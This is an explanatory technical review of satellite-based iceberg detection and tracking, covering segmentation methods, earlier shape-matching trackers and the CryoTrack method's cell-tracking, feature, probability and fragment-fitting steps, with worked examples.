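The team had 191 images of seven icebergs, which ranged from 54 to 1,052 square kilometres. They trained seven networks, each on six of the icebergs, and tested each network on the iceberg left out of its training, so the tests covered all 191 images. The median error in area was 4.1%, just above the 2% to 4% uncertainty of a hand-drawn outline. The trained system needs only a hundredth of a second per outline.

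An automatic brightness threshold, the Otsu method, did slightly better on this measure, with a median error of 3.6%. But the median hides the worst failures. When the threshold method failed, it often selected a stretch of coast many times larger than the iceberg, so its average error was 170%, compared with 15% for the U-Net. The F1 scores, calculated here from pixels, show where each method had trouble:

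| Conditions in the image | Share of images | U-Net | Otsu threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 46% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Fragments close to the iceberg | 24% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Sea ice | 14% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Coast | 8% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Dark iceberg | 5% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Another large iceberg | 3% | 0.96 | 0.18 |

A simple threshold was enough in open ocean. The U-Net outperformed it in sea ice and in images with a second large iceberg, but neither method could handle dark icebergs. The U-Net scored lower on images with fragments mainly because most of them showed two large icebergs, B31 and B42, and it tended to miss parts of these. It rarely counted fragments as part of the main iceberg. B31 looked bigger in the images than any iceberg in the network's training set, and the network missed 34% of its pixels.

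The two detectors' F1 scores are not comparable because one detector searched for every iceberg in a crowded sea and the other outlined a single iceberg near the middle of each image. Both detectors are several years old, and researchers have since mapped icebergs around all of Antarctica, as in the yearly counts by Chen and colleagues and the 2026 map of grounded icebergs.

In 2025, researchers were still working on how to detect icebergs within northern sea ice, where CFAR had failed in 2019. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Icebergs in Sea Ice Using SAR Imagery*, Jafari, Taylor and Karami applied machine learning to two-channel images from Canada's newest radar satellites, the RADARSAT Constellation Mission, with the North Atlantic in mind. These satellites can return to the same area after about 12 hours, so they produce far more images than analysts can process with tools that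 need their help. The smallest pieces of ice remained especially hard to detect and usually required sharper commercial images.

### Recognising an iceberg by its shape

An iceberg's last position is little help in finding it again after a long gap between images, so the trackers of this period, like CryoTrack after them, relied on shape. They turned each outline into a set of numbers and searched for the closest match.

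Silva and Bigg's program first compared sizes, treating two icebergs as a possible match if their combined difference in length, width and the square root of area was less than 500 metres. It then measured the distance from each iceberg's centre to its edge in 72 directions, 5 degrees apart. Since an iceberg may turn as it drifts, the program rotated one set of distances to find the closest fit with the other. It accepted the best-matching pair first, removed both icebergs from the search and moved on to the next pair.

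A person had found 46 matches among the three images from 1992. The program also proposed 46 matches, of which 32 were correct, 11 were wrong and 3 were uncertain. Most of the matched icebergs were aground, so they had not turned between images. Silva acknowledged that the test gave little evidence of how well the method would work on icebergs that rotate.

Barbat, Rackow and colleagues (2021) tracked icebergs on a much larger scale in *Automated iceberg tracking with a machine learning approach applied to SAR imagery*. They analysed 1,213 radar images of the Weddell Sea from 2002 to 2011 and followed 414 icebergs, between 3.4 and 3,612 square kilometres in area. The program re-identified them 3,134 times, an average of about 7.6 times per iceberg.

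Their method also measures the distance from centre to edge, but in 360 directions, and then sorts the distances by size so that the program can compare shapes directly without trying different rotations. For example, with only eight directions, a rectangular iceberg 4 kilometres long and 2 wide gives distances of 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.4 kilometres in order around the edge. If the iceberg turns by 90 degrees, the list begins at 1.0 instead. Sorted from shortest to longest, both lists become 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 2.0, 2.0. However, sorting discards the order of the distances, so two different shapes can have the same sorted list.

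Koo, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated tracking of iceberg B43 using Sentinel-1 SAR images*, used every pixel in the iceberg, not just its edge. Their program measures each pixel's distance from the centre and counts how many pixels fall into each band of distances. If *r*ᵢ is the number of pixels in band *i* for the known iceberg, and *t*ᵢ is the number for a candidate in a new image, their similarity is

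*S* = 1 − Σ|*t*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| / Σ*r*ᵢ

The program accepts a match only if it scores above 0.8, where an identical iceberg scores 1. It searches within 25 kilometres of the last known position and widens the search by 25 kilometres each time it finds no match. A person has to draw the first outline. The team ran the program on Google Earth Engine, which stores and processes satellite images online, so they did not need to download the images. In 2023, Koo's team published an automated method that uses the same service to detect and track medium and large icebergs.

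All these methods measure from the iceberg's centre, which causes errors when the edge of a satellite image cuts the iceberg off. The visible part has a different centre, so all the distances change. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *A New Method for Iceberg Tracking Using Contour Matching*, de Boer (2023) avoided the problem by comparing stretches of the outline. The idea came partly from a technique for matching the broken edges of ancient pottery.

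The method calculates the curvature *k* at each point along the outline:

*k* = (*x*′*y*″ − *y*′*x*″) / (*x*′² + *y*′²)^(3/2)

Here *x* and *y* are the coordinates of a point that moves along the outline, and the primes mark their first and second rates of change. Curvature is zero along a straight edge and large at a sharp corner. The program cuts the outline at its sharpest bends and compares each segment with those of the known iceberg, stretching or squeezing the segments slightly to allow for wear. It chooses the candidate with the most matching segments. Before this comparison, it removes candidates unless their area is between 40% and 250% of the known iceberg's and their solidity is within 0.05 of the known iceberg's.

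De Boer tested the program on 15 icebergs in the Weddell Sea, following each for a year. One iceberg of 450 square kilometres was visible in 133 images, and the program found it in 82 of them. Overall, the program identified the wrong iceberg 23% of the time. A person had to step in about twice a year for each iceberg, because the iceberg had drifted out of the search area or its outline had changed too much.

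In 74% of the correct matches, filtering left only one candidate, so comparing outlines made no difference. De Boer also ran a slightly modified version of Koo's method on the same icebergs. The two methods did about equally well on icebergs between 10 and 1,000 square kilometres. Contour matching was better for larger icebergs, which often extend beyond the image, and both methods were poor below 10 square kilometres, where many icebergs look alike. The results at either extreme are based on only one or two icebergs. Still, poor performance on small icebergs is a serious weakness for tracking fragments.

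### What happens when the iceberg breaks

These trackers search each new image for a shape they already know. When an iceberg breaks, that shape no longer exists. The rectangular iceberg from the earlier example shows the effect on the centre-to-edge distances:

| Iceberg or piece | Sorted distances from centre to edge (km) |
|---|---|
| Whole iceberg, 4 × 2 km | 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 2.0, 2.0 |
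| One of two equal halves, 2 × 2 km | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 |
| Larger piece of an uneven break, 3 × 2 km | 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Smaller piece of an uneven break, 1 × 2 km | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 |

When an iceberg breaks evenly, the two halves match each other but neither matches the parent. After an uneven break, the larger piece still resembles the parent, so a tracker might continue with it without recording the break. The smaller piece would then appear to be a new iceberg with no history.

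Silva and Bigg's program would reject both halves at the first step, because each is 2 kilometres shorter than the parent and the program allows a difference of only 500 metres. Koo's similarity score for a piece can never exceed that piece's share of the parent's area, so a half can score at most 0.5. Any fragment with less than 80% of the parent's area fails the test. At most one piece from any breakup can pass, and usually none will.

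Contour matching comes closest to handling a breakup, because each half keeps part of the original outline. De Boer notes that it can therefore follow an iceberg that has partly disintegrated. But the program selects only one match in each image, so it can follow only one half. If the iceberg breaks into three equal pieces, each has 33% of the original area and the area filter removes them all. A person then has to choose a piece and supply its outline as the new shape to look for.

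Barbat and colleagues wrote that their own method had the same limit, because sudden changes of shape make long-term tracking difficult. The icebergs they tracked lost an average of about 0.13% of their area a day, and from the combined losses they estimated that about 683 billion tonnes of ice were lost each year. That total includes meltwater and new child icebergs in unknown proportions, because the method measures how much ice an iceberg loses but does not follow the pieces.

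## How CryoTrack follows an iceberg that keeps its shape

CryoTrack works in two stages. The first links iceberg outlines that keep roughly the same shape from one image to the next, and the second fits fragments back into the iceberg they broke from. The first stage produces tracklets, each the path of one iceberg for as long as its shape stays recognisable. Earlier iceberg trackers did much the same as this first stage, but CryoTrack does this with software written to follow living cells under a microscope.

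### From the Amundsen Sea to a Canadian database

The project began in the Antarctic. Evans, Hosking and colleagues (2023) combined the British Antarctic Survey's iceberg detector with Bayesian Tracker, or Btrack, an open-source program for tracking cells. In their conference abstract, *Probabilistic detection and tracking of icebergs in the Amundsen Sea embayment*, they reported that they could follow icebergs from calving through fragmentation and had checked the results against synthetic data and hand-drawn annotations, but they gave no scores.

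By 2025 the team had moved to the Canadian database of ice islands (Evans, Fleming and colleagues, 2025, *Icebergs, Genealogy and Jigsaw Puzzles*). They chose it because it records which iceberg each fragment came from, so they could check the tracker's links against those made by an expert. The published tests therefore do not cover the sea where the project started.

Ben Evans, Andrew Fleming, Scott Hosking and Alan Lowe wrote both abstracts. Evans and Fleming work at the British Antarctic Survey. Hosking works there and at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, where Lowe also worked. Anna Crawford of the University of Stirling, who had led the 2018 papers on the Canadian database, joined them for the 2026 paper. Fleming and Hosking conceived the work, and Evans developed the method and wrote the code, with some help from the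 AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Lowe, one of Btrack's original authors, added the functions that the project needed. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, and the two institutes funded the work.

### Why a cell tracker, and where the comparison fails

Cells and icebergs pose similar problems for a tracker because both move, change shape, divide and eventually disappear, when cells die or icebergs melt. Biologists have spent years working on automatic tracking. In *Automated Deep Lineage Tree Analysis Using a Bayesian Single Cell Tracking Approach*, Ulicna, Vallardi and colleagues (2021) used Btrack to follow dog kidney cells in 44 films, each about 80 hours long. Btrack recovered more than 20,000 cell tracks and arranged them in family trees up to eight generations deep.

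The comparison with cells fails at division, because a cell splits in two but an iceberg may break into many pieces at once. Evans and colleagues knew of no tracking method, for cells or anything else, designed to handle a split into more than two pieces.

Icebergs also move much farther than cells between images. The cell films had one image every four minutes, whereas the Canadian analysts aimed for one outline every two weeks. In another study of cells, *Quantification of collective signalling in time-lapse microscopy images*, Btrack searched for each cell within 22.75 micrometres of its last position, about the width of the largest cells. CryoTrack searches within 100 kilometres, 100 times the width of a square iceberg with an area of 1 square kilometre. Many other icebergs may lie within that distance, but size helps to tell them apart because the areas in the Canadian database span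 five orders of magnitude.

### Turning image dates into time steps

Evans and colleagues tested CryoTrack on the part of the database that covers the floating tongue of Petermann Glacier and nearby waters. Ice from glaciers farther north also drifts through this area. The area has the densest cluster of outlines in the database and the largest number of very small icebergs, so the team expected tracking to be hardest there.

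Cell films cover the same field of view in every frame, but a satellite image usually shows only part of the study area. The team ordered and numbered all the dates with at least one outline, which gave 706 time steps between 2008 and 2013. The steps vary in length but average about three days.

Suppose one satellite image shows the north of the area on 1 June, another shows the south on 2 June, and a third shows the north again on 9 June. These dates become steps 1, 2 and 3, although the first gap is one day and the second is a week. An iceberg in the north has no outline at step 2 because that image doesn't cover it, but the list of outlines looks the same as if the iceberg had disappeared.

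The numbers that identify each iceberg, its parent and its root (the first iceberg in its lineage) come from the Canadian analysts' work and are the answers for scoring CryoTrack. The program forms a tracklet using only each outline's shape, position and time step.

### Why every outline has 256 points

Before comparing outlines, CryoTrack redraws each one with 256 evenly spaced points, whatever the iceberg's size. Both referees asked why the number didn't vary, and Evans and colleagues gave several reasons in their replies.

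One reason to limit the number of points in each outline is computing time, mainly in the later stage that fits fragments to parents by comparing short stretches of their outlines. Two outlines of 256 points have about 65,000 pairs of starting points to compare, while two outlines of 10,000 points have 100 million. The hand-drawn outlines already have few enough points, but an automatic detector that traces every pixel along the edge could produce tens or hundreds of thousands.

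Using a fixed number of points also helps the program favour matches between icebergs of similar size, because the bumps recorded on a large iceberg tend to be bigger in metres. The team suspects that iceberg edges are partly fractal, which means that a small stretch, when enlarged, looks much like a large one. In that case, spacing the points a set number of metres apart might make the edges of large and small icebergs look alike. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for the fractal idea.

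The researchers chose 256 points as a compromise. That is enough to describe a large iceberg's main features without adding many unnecessary points to a small one.

This spacing makes small fragments harder to match to the large icebergs they broke from. The points are about 156 metres apart on a square iceberg of 100 square kilometres, but about 16 metres apart on a square fragment of 1 square kilometre. A stretch of edge with 10 points on the iceberg therefore has about 100 on the fragment. Using the same distance between points on every iceberg might have worked better for such pairs, but the team prioritised large icebergs because they carry the most fresh water.

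One referee also pointed out that identical icebergs could produce different measurements if the points fell in different places along their edges. The team expected this to have little effect as long as the program spaced the points the same way each time.

### Describing a shape with five numbers

CryoTrack next reduces each outline to five numbers. Three are the outline's area, length and perimeter. The other two summarise the shape in more detail, and the program calculates them in two steps.

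The first step uses elliptical Fourier descriptors, a way of building a closed curve from ellipses. Imagine a point that travels once around the edge of an iceberg. Its east–west position *x* rises and falls along the way and returns to its starting value, as does its north–south position *y*. Each can therefore be written as a sum of waves:

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + Σ [*a*ₙ cos(2π*nt*) + *b*ₙ sin(2π*nt*)]

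*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ + Σ [*c*ₙ cos(2π*nt*) + *d*ₙ sin(2π*nt*)]

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1 over one lap, and *n*, the order of the wave, is the number of times it repeats in that lap. The first order alone traces an ellipse, and higher orders add corners, bays and bumps. CryoTrack uses ten orders with four coefficients each (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*), so it describes every outline with 40 numbers. Ten orders can't capture details much shorter than a tenth of the perimeter.

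The program adjusts the coefficients so that they stay the same when an iceberg drifts or turns. It keeps the effect of size because size helps tell icebergs apart. Unlike the sorted distances that Barbat and colleagues used, the coefficients also preserve the order of features around the edge.

The second step uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to reduce the 40 numbers to two. UMAP finds the outlines whose 40 numbers are most alike, then arranges all the outlines on a flat map so that similar ones stay close together. An outline's two coordinates on this map become its last two features. Two outlines with nearly the same coordinates should have similar shapes, though the coordinates have no physical meaning on their own.

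Finally, CryoTrack rescales all five features to run from 0 to 1. According to Btrack's *Using features during tracking*, the software leaves users to account for any differences in scale between features. Without rescaling, an area in square metres would be millions of times larger than a map coordinate and would dominate the comparison.

Rescaling may make small icebergs harder to tell apart by area. On a linear scale where the largest iceberg, at 250 square kilometres, has a value of 1, icebergs of 0.5 and 1 square kilometre would have values of about 0.002 and 0.004. The program would then have to distinguish them mainly by their other features.

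### Measuring how alike two icebergs are

Btrack compares two icebergs by their cosine distance. It treats each set of five features as an arrow in five-dimensional space and measures the angle between the two arrows. For icebergs with features *u*₁ to *u*₅ and *v*₁ to *v*₅, the distance is

*d* = 1 − Σ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ*u*ᵢ² × √Σ*v*ᵢ²)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It depends on the proportions among the five features, so halving all of them would leave the arrow's direction unchanged. A smaller iceberg's arrow is still likely to point in a different direction, because the iceberg's map coordinates do not necessarily shrink in proportion to its area.

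Evans and colleagues found a median distance of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ (an angle of about 0.005 degrees) between outlines of the same iceberg at different times, and 0.05 (about 18 degrees) between outlines of different icebergs. The second distance is more than ten million times the first, which the team took as a sign that the five features separate icebergs well.

The contrast arises partly because the analysts copied and trimmed outlines, which left many outlines of the same iceberg almost identical. The distances between an automatic detector's outlines of one iceberg would probably be much larger.

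The medians are also a poor guide to the hardest cases. Half of all pairs of different icebergs are closer than 0.05, and a small iceberg in a crowded fjord may have several neighbours of nearly the same size and shape. The program makes a mistake if just one neighbour resembles the iceberg more closely than the iceberg's own next outline does.

### The table of beliefs

At each time step, Btrack uses a table of probabilities to determine which of the new outlines, if any, continues each existing tracklet. According to Btrack's *BayesianTracker*, the use of this table comes from a 2007 paper by Manjunath Narayana and Donna Haverkamp. Narayana developed the approach in *Automatic Tracking of Moving Objects in Video for Surveillance Applications* to follow objects such as cars in outdoor video, where trees often hid them for a few frames.

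If there are *N* tracklets and *M* new outlines, the table has *N* rows and *M* + 1 columns. The extra column gives the probability that the tracklet is "lost", meaning that none of the new outlines belongs to it. Every entry starts at 1/(*M* + 1). Btrack then goes through the outlines within the search radius and revises the probabilities according to how closely the shapes match.

In the version that Narayana sets out, the new probability of a match is

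*b*ₙₑ𝓌 = *Lb* / [*Lb* + *q*(1 − *b*)]

Here *b* is the old probability, *L* is the chance of seeing this much similarity if the outline belongs to the tracklet, and *q* is the chance if it does not. The program then scales the other entries in the row by the same factor so that the row still adds up to 1.

Suppose CryoTrack is following icebergs A, B and C, and a new image shows four outlines, all within 100 kilometres of all three. Iceberg A closely matches outline 1, and B closely matches outline 2. Iceberg C has broken in half since the last image, and the halves are outlines 3 and 4. The values of *L* below are invented:

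| Iceberg | Outline 1 | Outline 2 | Outline 3 | Outline 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With four outlines and a "lost" column, every probability starts at 0.20. Let *q* be 0.1, the default in Btrack's *MotionModel*. For iceberg A and outline 1, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80), or 0.70. The other four entries in the row fall from 0.20 to about 0.07 each. After the program has considered every outline for every iceberg, the table looks like this:

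| Iceberg | Outline 1 | Outline 2 | Outline 3 | Outline 4 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.76** | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.04 | **0.72** | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.50** |

Btrack chooses the highest probability in each row. It adds outline 1 to A's tracklet and outline 2 to B's, and marks C as lost. Outlines 3 and 4 are unassigned, so each starts a new tracklet. So far the program has recorded one missing iceberg and two new ones, but not that C broke up. The second stage of CryoTrack has to determine whether the new icebergs are related to the missing one.

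One referee asked whether two outlines had to be closer than some fixed distance, such as 0.05, to count as the same iceberg. Evans and colleagues replied that there was no such threshold, because the decision depends on the probabilities of all the alternatives. In this example, though, an outline can beat "lost" only if its *L* is greater than 0.1, so a higher *q* would make the program classify an iceberg as "lost" more readily.

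### Waiting for a lost iceberg

A lost iceberg may be outside the latest image, so Btrack keeps its tracklet open and fills the gap with dummy entries. CryoTrack limits this to six time steps. If a matching outline appears within that time, the tracklet continues. Otherwise the tracklet ends, and the iceberg gets a new one if it reappears.

Six steps last about two and a half weeks on average, slightly longer than the two weeks the Canadian analysts aimed for between outlines. But if satellites image some part of the area every day, six steps pass in six days. If those images were all of the south, a tracklet in the north could end before any satellite had imaged the north again.

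Enlarging the study area makes this worse, because each new region adds more dates without adding any views of the icebergs elsewhere. This is partly why Evans and colleagues chose a fairly small part of the database. They describe their treatment of time as naive and conclude that larger areas will need a better one.

The team set both the 100-kilometre radius and the six-step limit by experiment. Raising either tends to produce more false links between different icebergs, while lowering either tends to split a single iceberg's path into pieces.

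The waiting period can also help when two icebergs touch and a detector outlines them as one. Both icebergs would seem to vanish, and a larger one would appear. If they separated within six steps, Btrack would probably match them to their old shapes and continue both tracklets. If they stayed together longer, the combined shape would keep its own tracklet, and CryoTrack would treat the separation as a breakup.

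### The parts of Btrack that CryoTrack does not use

Btrack normally relies on movement as well as appearance. It assumes a cell will keep about the same speed and direction, predicts where the cell will be in the next frame, and favours matches near that point. The standard model always counts the time between frames as 1, which works for images taken every four minutes but not for CryoTrack's uneven steps. An iceberg drifting steadily at 5 kilometres a day would move 5 kilometres in a one-day step and 40 in an eight-day step, so it would seem to have sped up eightfold. Real icebergs also change course and run aground, which makes them even harder to predict.

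Evans and colleagues therefore switched off the motion model and matched icebergs by their five features alone. The program still considers only outlines within 100 kilometres, but it does not favour the nearer ones.

CryoTrack also leaves out global optimisation, the step in which Btrack joins tracklets into longer tracks and family trees. In this step, Btrack compares several explanations for each tracklet. The tracklet may be a false detection, for example, or it may have started at the edge of the image, continued an earlier tracklet or come from a cell that divided. Btrack then selects the combination of explanations that best fits all the tracklets. It allows a tracklet to split into two daughters, but not three or more. For cells, it can also use visible changes in the nucleus as a sign of division, but an iceberg's outline has no equivalent.

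Global optimisation can be used to assess whether an object entered or left across the edge of the area, but it needs the motion model to do so. Without that model, CryoTrack cannot compare the possibility that a new iceberg drifted in from elsewhere with the possibility that it broke off a known one. The team plans to add such a comparison.

### What "unsupervised" means here

Evans and colleagues call CryoTrack unsupervised because they did not train it on examples of correct links. UMAP groups outlines by similarity, without labels showing which ones are the same iceberg, and Btrack applies the same rules to every pair.

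Many recent cell trackers are supervised. Trackastra, for example, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn from labelled images which cells belong together. The team could not do this with the Canadian database because they had its outlines but not the underlying radar images, and they knew of no other suitable training data. An unsupervised method should also be easier to use in a new region, since nobody has to label thousands of icebergs there first.

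The Canadian analysts' links still influenced the method, because Evans and colleagues developed CryoTrack and measured its accuracy on the same part of the database. Its settings may therefore suit the ice near Petermann Glacier better than ice elsewhere. The researchers expect the best radius and waiting time to depend on the size of the area, how often satellites image it and how the icebergs there move.

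## How CryoTrack fits fragments back into the iceberg they broke from

In the example of icebergs A, B and C, CryoTrack's first stage lost track of C and left outlines 3 and 4 with no known history. The second stage tests whether outlines 3 and 4 fit together inside C's last outline. Evans and colleagues compare the task to a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the pieces. Some fragments are also missing, and melting has worn down the edges of the rest.

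### What starts the search

When an iceberg doesn't match any existing tracklet, the program starts a new one and looks for the iceberg's parent. Evans and colleagues assume that the iceberg most likely broke off a larger one. That assumption is reasonable in open water but weaker near a glacier, where new icebergs calve from the ice front, and at the edge of the study area, where icebergs drift in from outside.

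A candidate parent is an iceberg that has either disappeared or lost enough area to account for the new iceberg. It must also be larger than the new iceberg, and the outline used for the comparison must come from the previous six time steps.

When the possible parent is still visible, the program has to work out which part of it is missing. Suppose an iceberg shrinks from 100 to 94 square kilometres, and a new iceberg of 5 square kilometres appears nearby. The program treats the old outline as the candidate parent and both current outlines as candidate children. It fits the larger one first and cuts it out of the parent, which leaves a gap of about 6 square kilometres where the edge used to be. Then it tests whether the new iceberg fits into the gap. If the program didn't cut out the larger iceberg first, the smaller one could fit almost anywhere inside the old outline.

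### Narrowing the search with a map of the drift

Comparing outlines takes a lot of computing, and the more icebergs the program compares, the more likely it is to find a false match. It therefore considers only candidate parents in places the child could plausibly have drifted from. It estimates these places from the tracklets, which show how icebergs in the area usually move.

The program first breaks each tracklet into movements of one time step. If two sightings of an iceberg are two steps and 10 kilometres apart, the program divides the distance evenly into 5 kilometres per step. It then uses radial basis function interpolation, a way of fitting a smooth surface to scattered measurements, to estimate the typical movement at each point on a 25 × 25 grid. The result is a map of arrows that covers the whole study area.

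To find where a child may have come from, the program starts at the grid point nearest the child and follows the arrows backwards. It takes one step back for each time step between the child's first sighting and the candidate parent's last one. Real icebergs stray from the typical path, so at each step the program spreads the estimated position into a bell curve:

*p* = exp(−*r*² / 2σ²)

Here *r* is the distance from the estimated position, and σ (sigma), the width of the curve, is 5,000 metres. The program accumulates the values from all the steps and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It keeps a candidate parent only if the value at the parent's last position is above 0.05.

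For a gap of one time step, the value falls to 0.05 at a distance of σ√(2 ln 20), or about 12 kilometres. The first stage searches up to 100 kilometres from each iceberg, and a circle with a 12-kilometre radius covers about 1.5% of that area. In reply to a referee, Evans and colleagues explained that the 100-kilometre radius is fixed and applies only to tracklets, while the search for parents depends on the observed drift and the time between sightings.

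Suppose icebergs in part of the strait typically move 4 kilometres south in each time step, and a new iceberg appears there three steps after two others were last visible. The program would trace the new iceberg's path back about 12 kilometres north. It would keep the iceberg last seen 15 kilometres to the north as a possible parent and reject the one last seen 20 kilometres to the south.

The σ of 5 kilometres is a compromise. In the drift map, the movement per step has a standard deviation of 3.4 kilometres from east to west and 8.7 kilometres from north to south, so using 5 kilometres for both probably makes the search area wider than necessary and too short along the main direction of drift.

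The map also gives only one typical movement for each place, regardless of the season or the iceberg's size, although wind pushes small icebergs more strongly. It measures movement per time step, so it mixes movements over one day with movements over a week or more.

### Reducing an edge to bumps and bays

The five features from the first stage are of little use for matching a fragment to its parent, because the fragment has a different area, length and overall shape. But the two may still share a stretch of the parent's original edge. The program needs to recognise that stretch even though the fragment has drifted and turned since the breakup.

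CryoTrack begins by using the software package pyefd to fit a smooth curve to each outline. The curve is the same kind of Fourier series as in the first stage, but with five orders of waves instead of ten. More orders would follow the outline more closely, but this step requires a loose fit. Five orders reproduce the iceberg's broad shape but leave out bumps and bays much shorter than about a fifth of its perimeter.

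The program then measures the distance from each of the outline's 256 points to the nearest point on the smooth curve. It gives the distance a minus sign where the outline lies outside the curve, so a bump becomes a run of negative numbers and a bay becomes a run of positive ones. The smooth curve drifts and turns with the iceberg, so these movements do not change the numbers.

This step turns a two-dimensional shape into a row of 256 numbers, but the same feature can look different in the parent's numbers and the child's. The program fits a separate smooth curve to each iceberg, and the child's curve follows smaller features than the parent's. If the parent's perimeter is 40 kilometres, its curve misses features much shorter than 8 kilometres; for a child with a perimeter of 10 kilometres, the limit is 2 kilometres. A bay 3 kilometres long would show up clearly in the parent's numbers but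 only faintly in the child's, because the child's curve would follow much of it. The program can therefore rely only on features that are short compared with both perimeters.

### Comparing two stretches of edge

The program slides a window of ten points along each row of numbers and compares every stretch of the child's edge with every stretch of the parent's, about 65,000 pairs in all.

Subtracting the numbers point by point would often miss a true match. The program spaces the points differently on icebergs of different sizes, and melting alters the edge, so the same bay may begin at the third point of one stretch and the fourth point of the other. Dynamic time warping allows for such shifts. Researchers first used it in speech recognition, where people may say the same word at different speeds (Mueller, 2007, *Dynamic Time Warping*).

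The method pairs each number in either sequence with one or more numbers in the other, keeping both sequences in order. The first numbers of the two sequences must pair with each other, and so must the last. Each pair gets a penalty that grows with the difference between its two numbers, and the method finds the pairing with the lowest total penalty.

It does this by filling in a table. For sequences *x* and *y*, the entry *D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of pairing the first *i* numbers of *x* with the first *j* numbers of *y*:

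*D*(*i*, *j*) = (*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² + min{*D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1)}

The calculation sets *D*(0, 0) to 0 and every other entry in row 0 or column 0 to infinity. The distance between the sequences is the square root of the last entry in the table. This version of the formula comes from Meert's *DTW*, the documentation for the software package that CryoTrack uses. AudioLabs' *Dynamic Time Warping (DTW)* has an example that uses the plain difference between two numbers as the cost. Squaring the difference instead gives more weight to a single large mismatch.

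Take a stretch of four points from a parent and four from a possible child, with the distances in tens of metres. The parent's numbers are 1, 4, 2, 1, and the child's are 1, 1, 4, 2. Both describe a small bay, but its deepest point comes second on the parent and third on the child. The squared differences are:

| | Child: 1 | Child: 1 | Child: 4 | Child: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent: 1** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
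| **Parent: 4** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| **Parent: 2** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Parent: 1** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

To get the total costs, the program starts in the top left corner. To each squared difference, it adds the smallest of the totals directly above, directly to the left and diagonally above to the left. In the second row and third column, for example, the squared difference is 0 and the three neighbouring totals are 9, 9 and 0, so the new total is 0. The full table is below, with the cheapest pairing in bold:

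| | Child: 1 | Child: 1 | Child: 4 | Child: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent: 1** | **0** | **0** | 9 | 10 |
| **Parent: 4** | 9 | 9 | **0** | 4 |
| **Parent: 2** | 10 | 10 | 4 | **0** |
| **Parent: 1** | 10 | 10 | 13 | **1** |

The last entry is 1, so the distance is √1 = 1, or 10 metres. The pairing with the smallest total difference matches the parent's first point with the child's first two, which lines up the deepest points of the two bays. The only mismatch is at the end, where the parent's last point has to pair with the child's. A point-by-point comparison would give √(0 + 9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.7, and make the two stretches look quite different.

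Sequences from edges with different shapes still differ after warping. If the child's numbers were 4, 1, 1, 4, the same calculation would give √19, or about 4.4, because that stretch has a bump where the parent has a bay, and shifting along the edge cannot remove the difference.

The table also greatly reduces the computation. Two stretches of ten points can be paired in about 1.5 million ways, but the table has only 100 entries. Even so, comparing every stretch of one child with every stretch of one parent means filling in about 6.5 million entries.

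The method's tolerance can produce false matches. Mueller notes that two different sequences can have a distance of zero, because repeating a number adds nothing to the distance. For example, the distance between the sequences (1, 4) and (1, 1, 4, 4, 4) is zero. A narrow bay on one iceberg may therefore match a wide bay of the same depth on another.

Warping also cannot fully correct for the wider spacing of points on a large parent. It must still match the first point of one stretch to the first point of the other, and the last to the last. If ten points cover twice as much edge on the parent as on the child, at most half of the parent's stretch can match the child's.

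### Placing the child on the parent

Once it has found the two stretches with the lowest distance, the program goes back to their positions on the map. It calculates the rotation and shift that bring the child's ten points as close as possible to the parent's. If the child's points are *c*ᵢ and the parent's are *p*ᵢ, it finds the rotation *R* and shift *s* that minimise

Σ |*Rc*ᵢ + *s* − *p*ᵢ|²

It then moves the whole child in the same way, so that the child lies on top of the parent.

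Ten points on a short stretch of edge do not fix the angle very precisely, and a small error in the angle shifts points farther from that stretch by more. If the angle is wrong by 2 degrees, a point on the child 5 kilometres from the matched stretch will be about 170 metres out of place. Evans and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in position came from the angle.

The program corrects these errors with a method called iterative closest point, which uses all the points on both outlines. It pairs each point with the nearest one on the other outline, then moves the child by the small rotation and shift that best close the gaps. This can change which points are nearest, so the program repeats both steps until the child settles into place. The child can settle in the wrong place if it starts from a bad position, so CryoTrack uses the matched stretches of edge to set the starting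 position.

Next, the program accepts the placement only if more than 96% of the child's area lies within the parent's outline. A child of 25 square kilometres, for example, must have less than 1 square kilometre outside. The rule allows for some error because no outline is exact. When a referee asked where the 96% figure came from, Evans and colleagues replied that they had found it by experiment.

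If the child fails the test, the program tries the pair of stretches with the next lowest distance. It continues until it finds an acceptable placement or reaches the median of all the distances, so it may try more than 30,000 placements before it rejects a parent. It keeps the first placement that passes for that parent, even if a later one would have fitted better.

Several candidate parents may pass the test, so the program also needs a score to choose between them. It uses the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the points that match:

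RMSE = √(Σ*d*ₖ² / *K*)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance between the two points in a matched pair, and *K* is the number of pairs. If three pairs of points are 20, 30 and 40 metres apart, the RMSE is about 31 metres. A lower RMSE means a closer fit.

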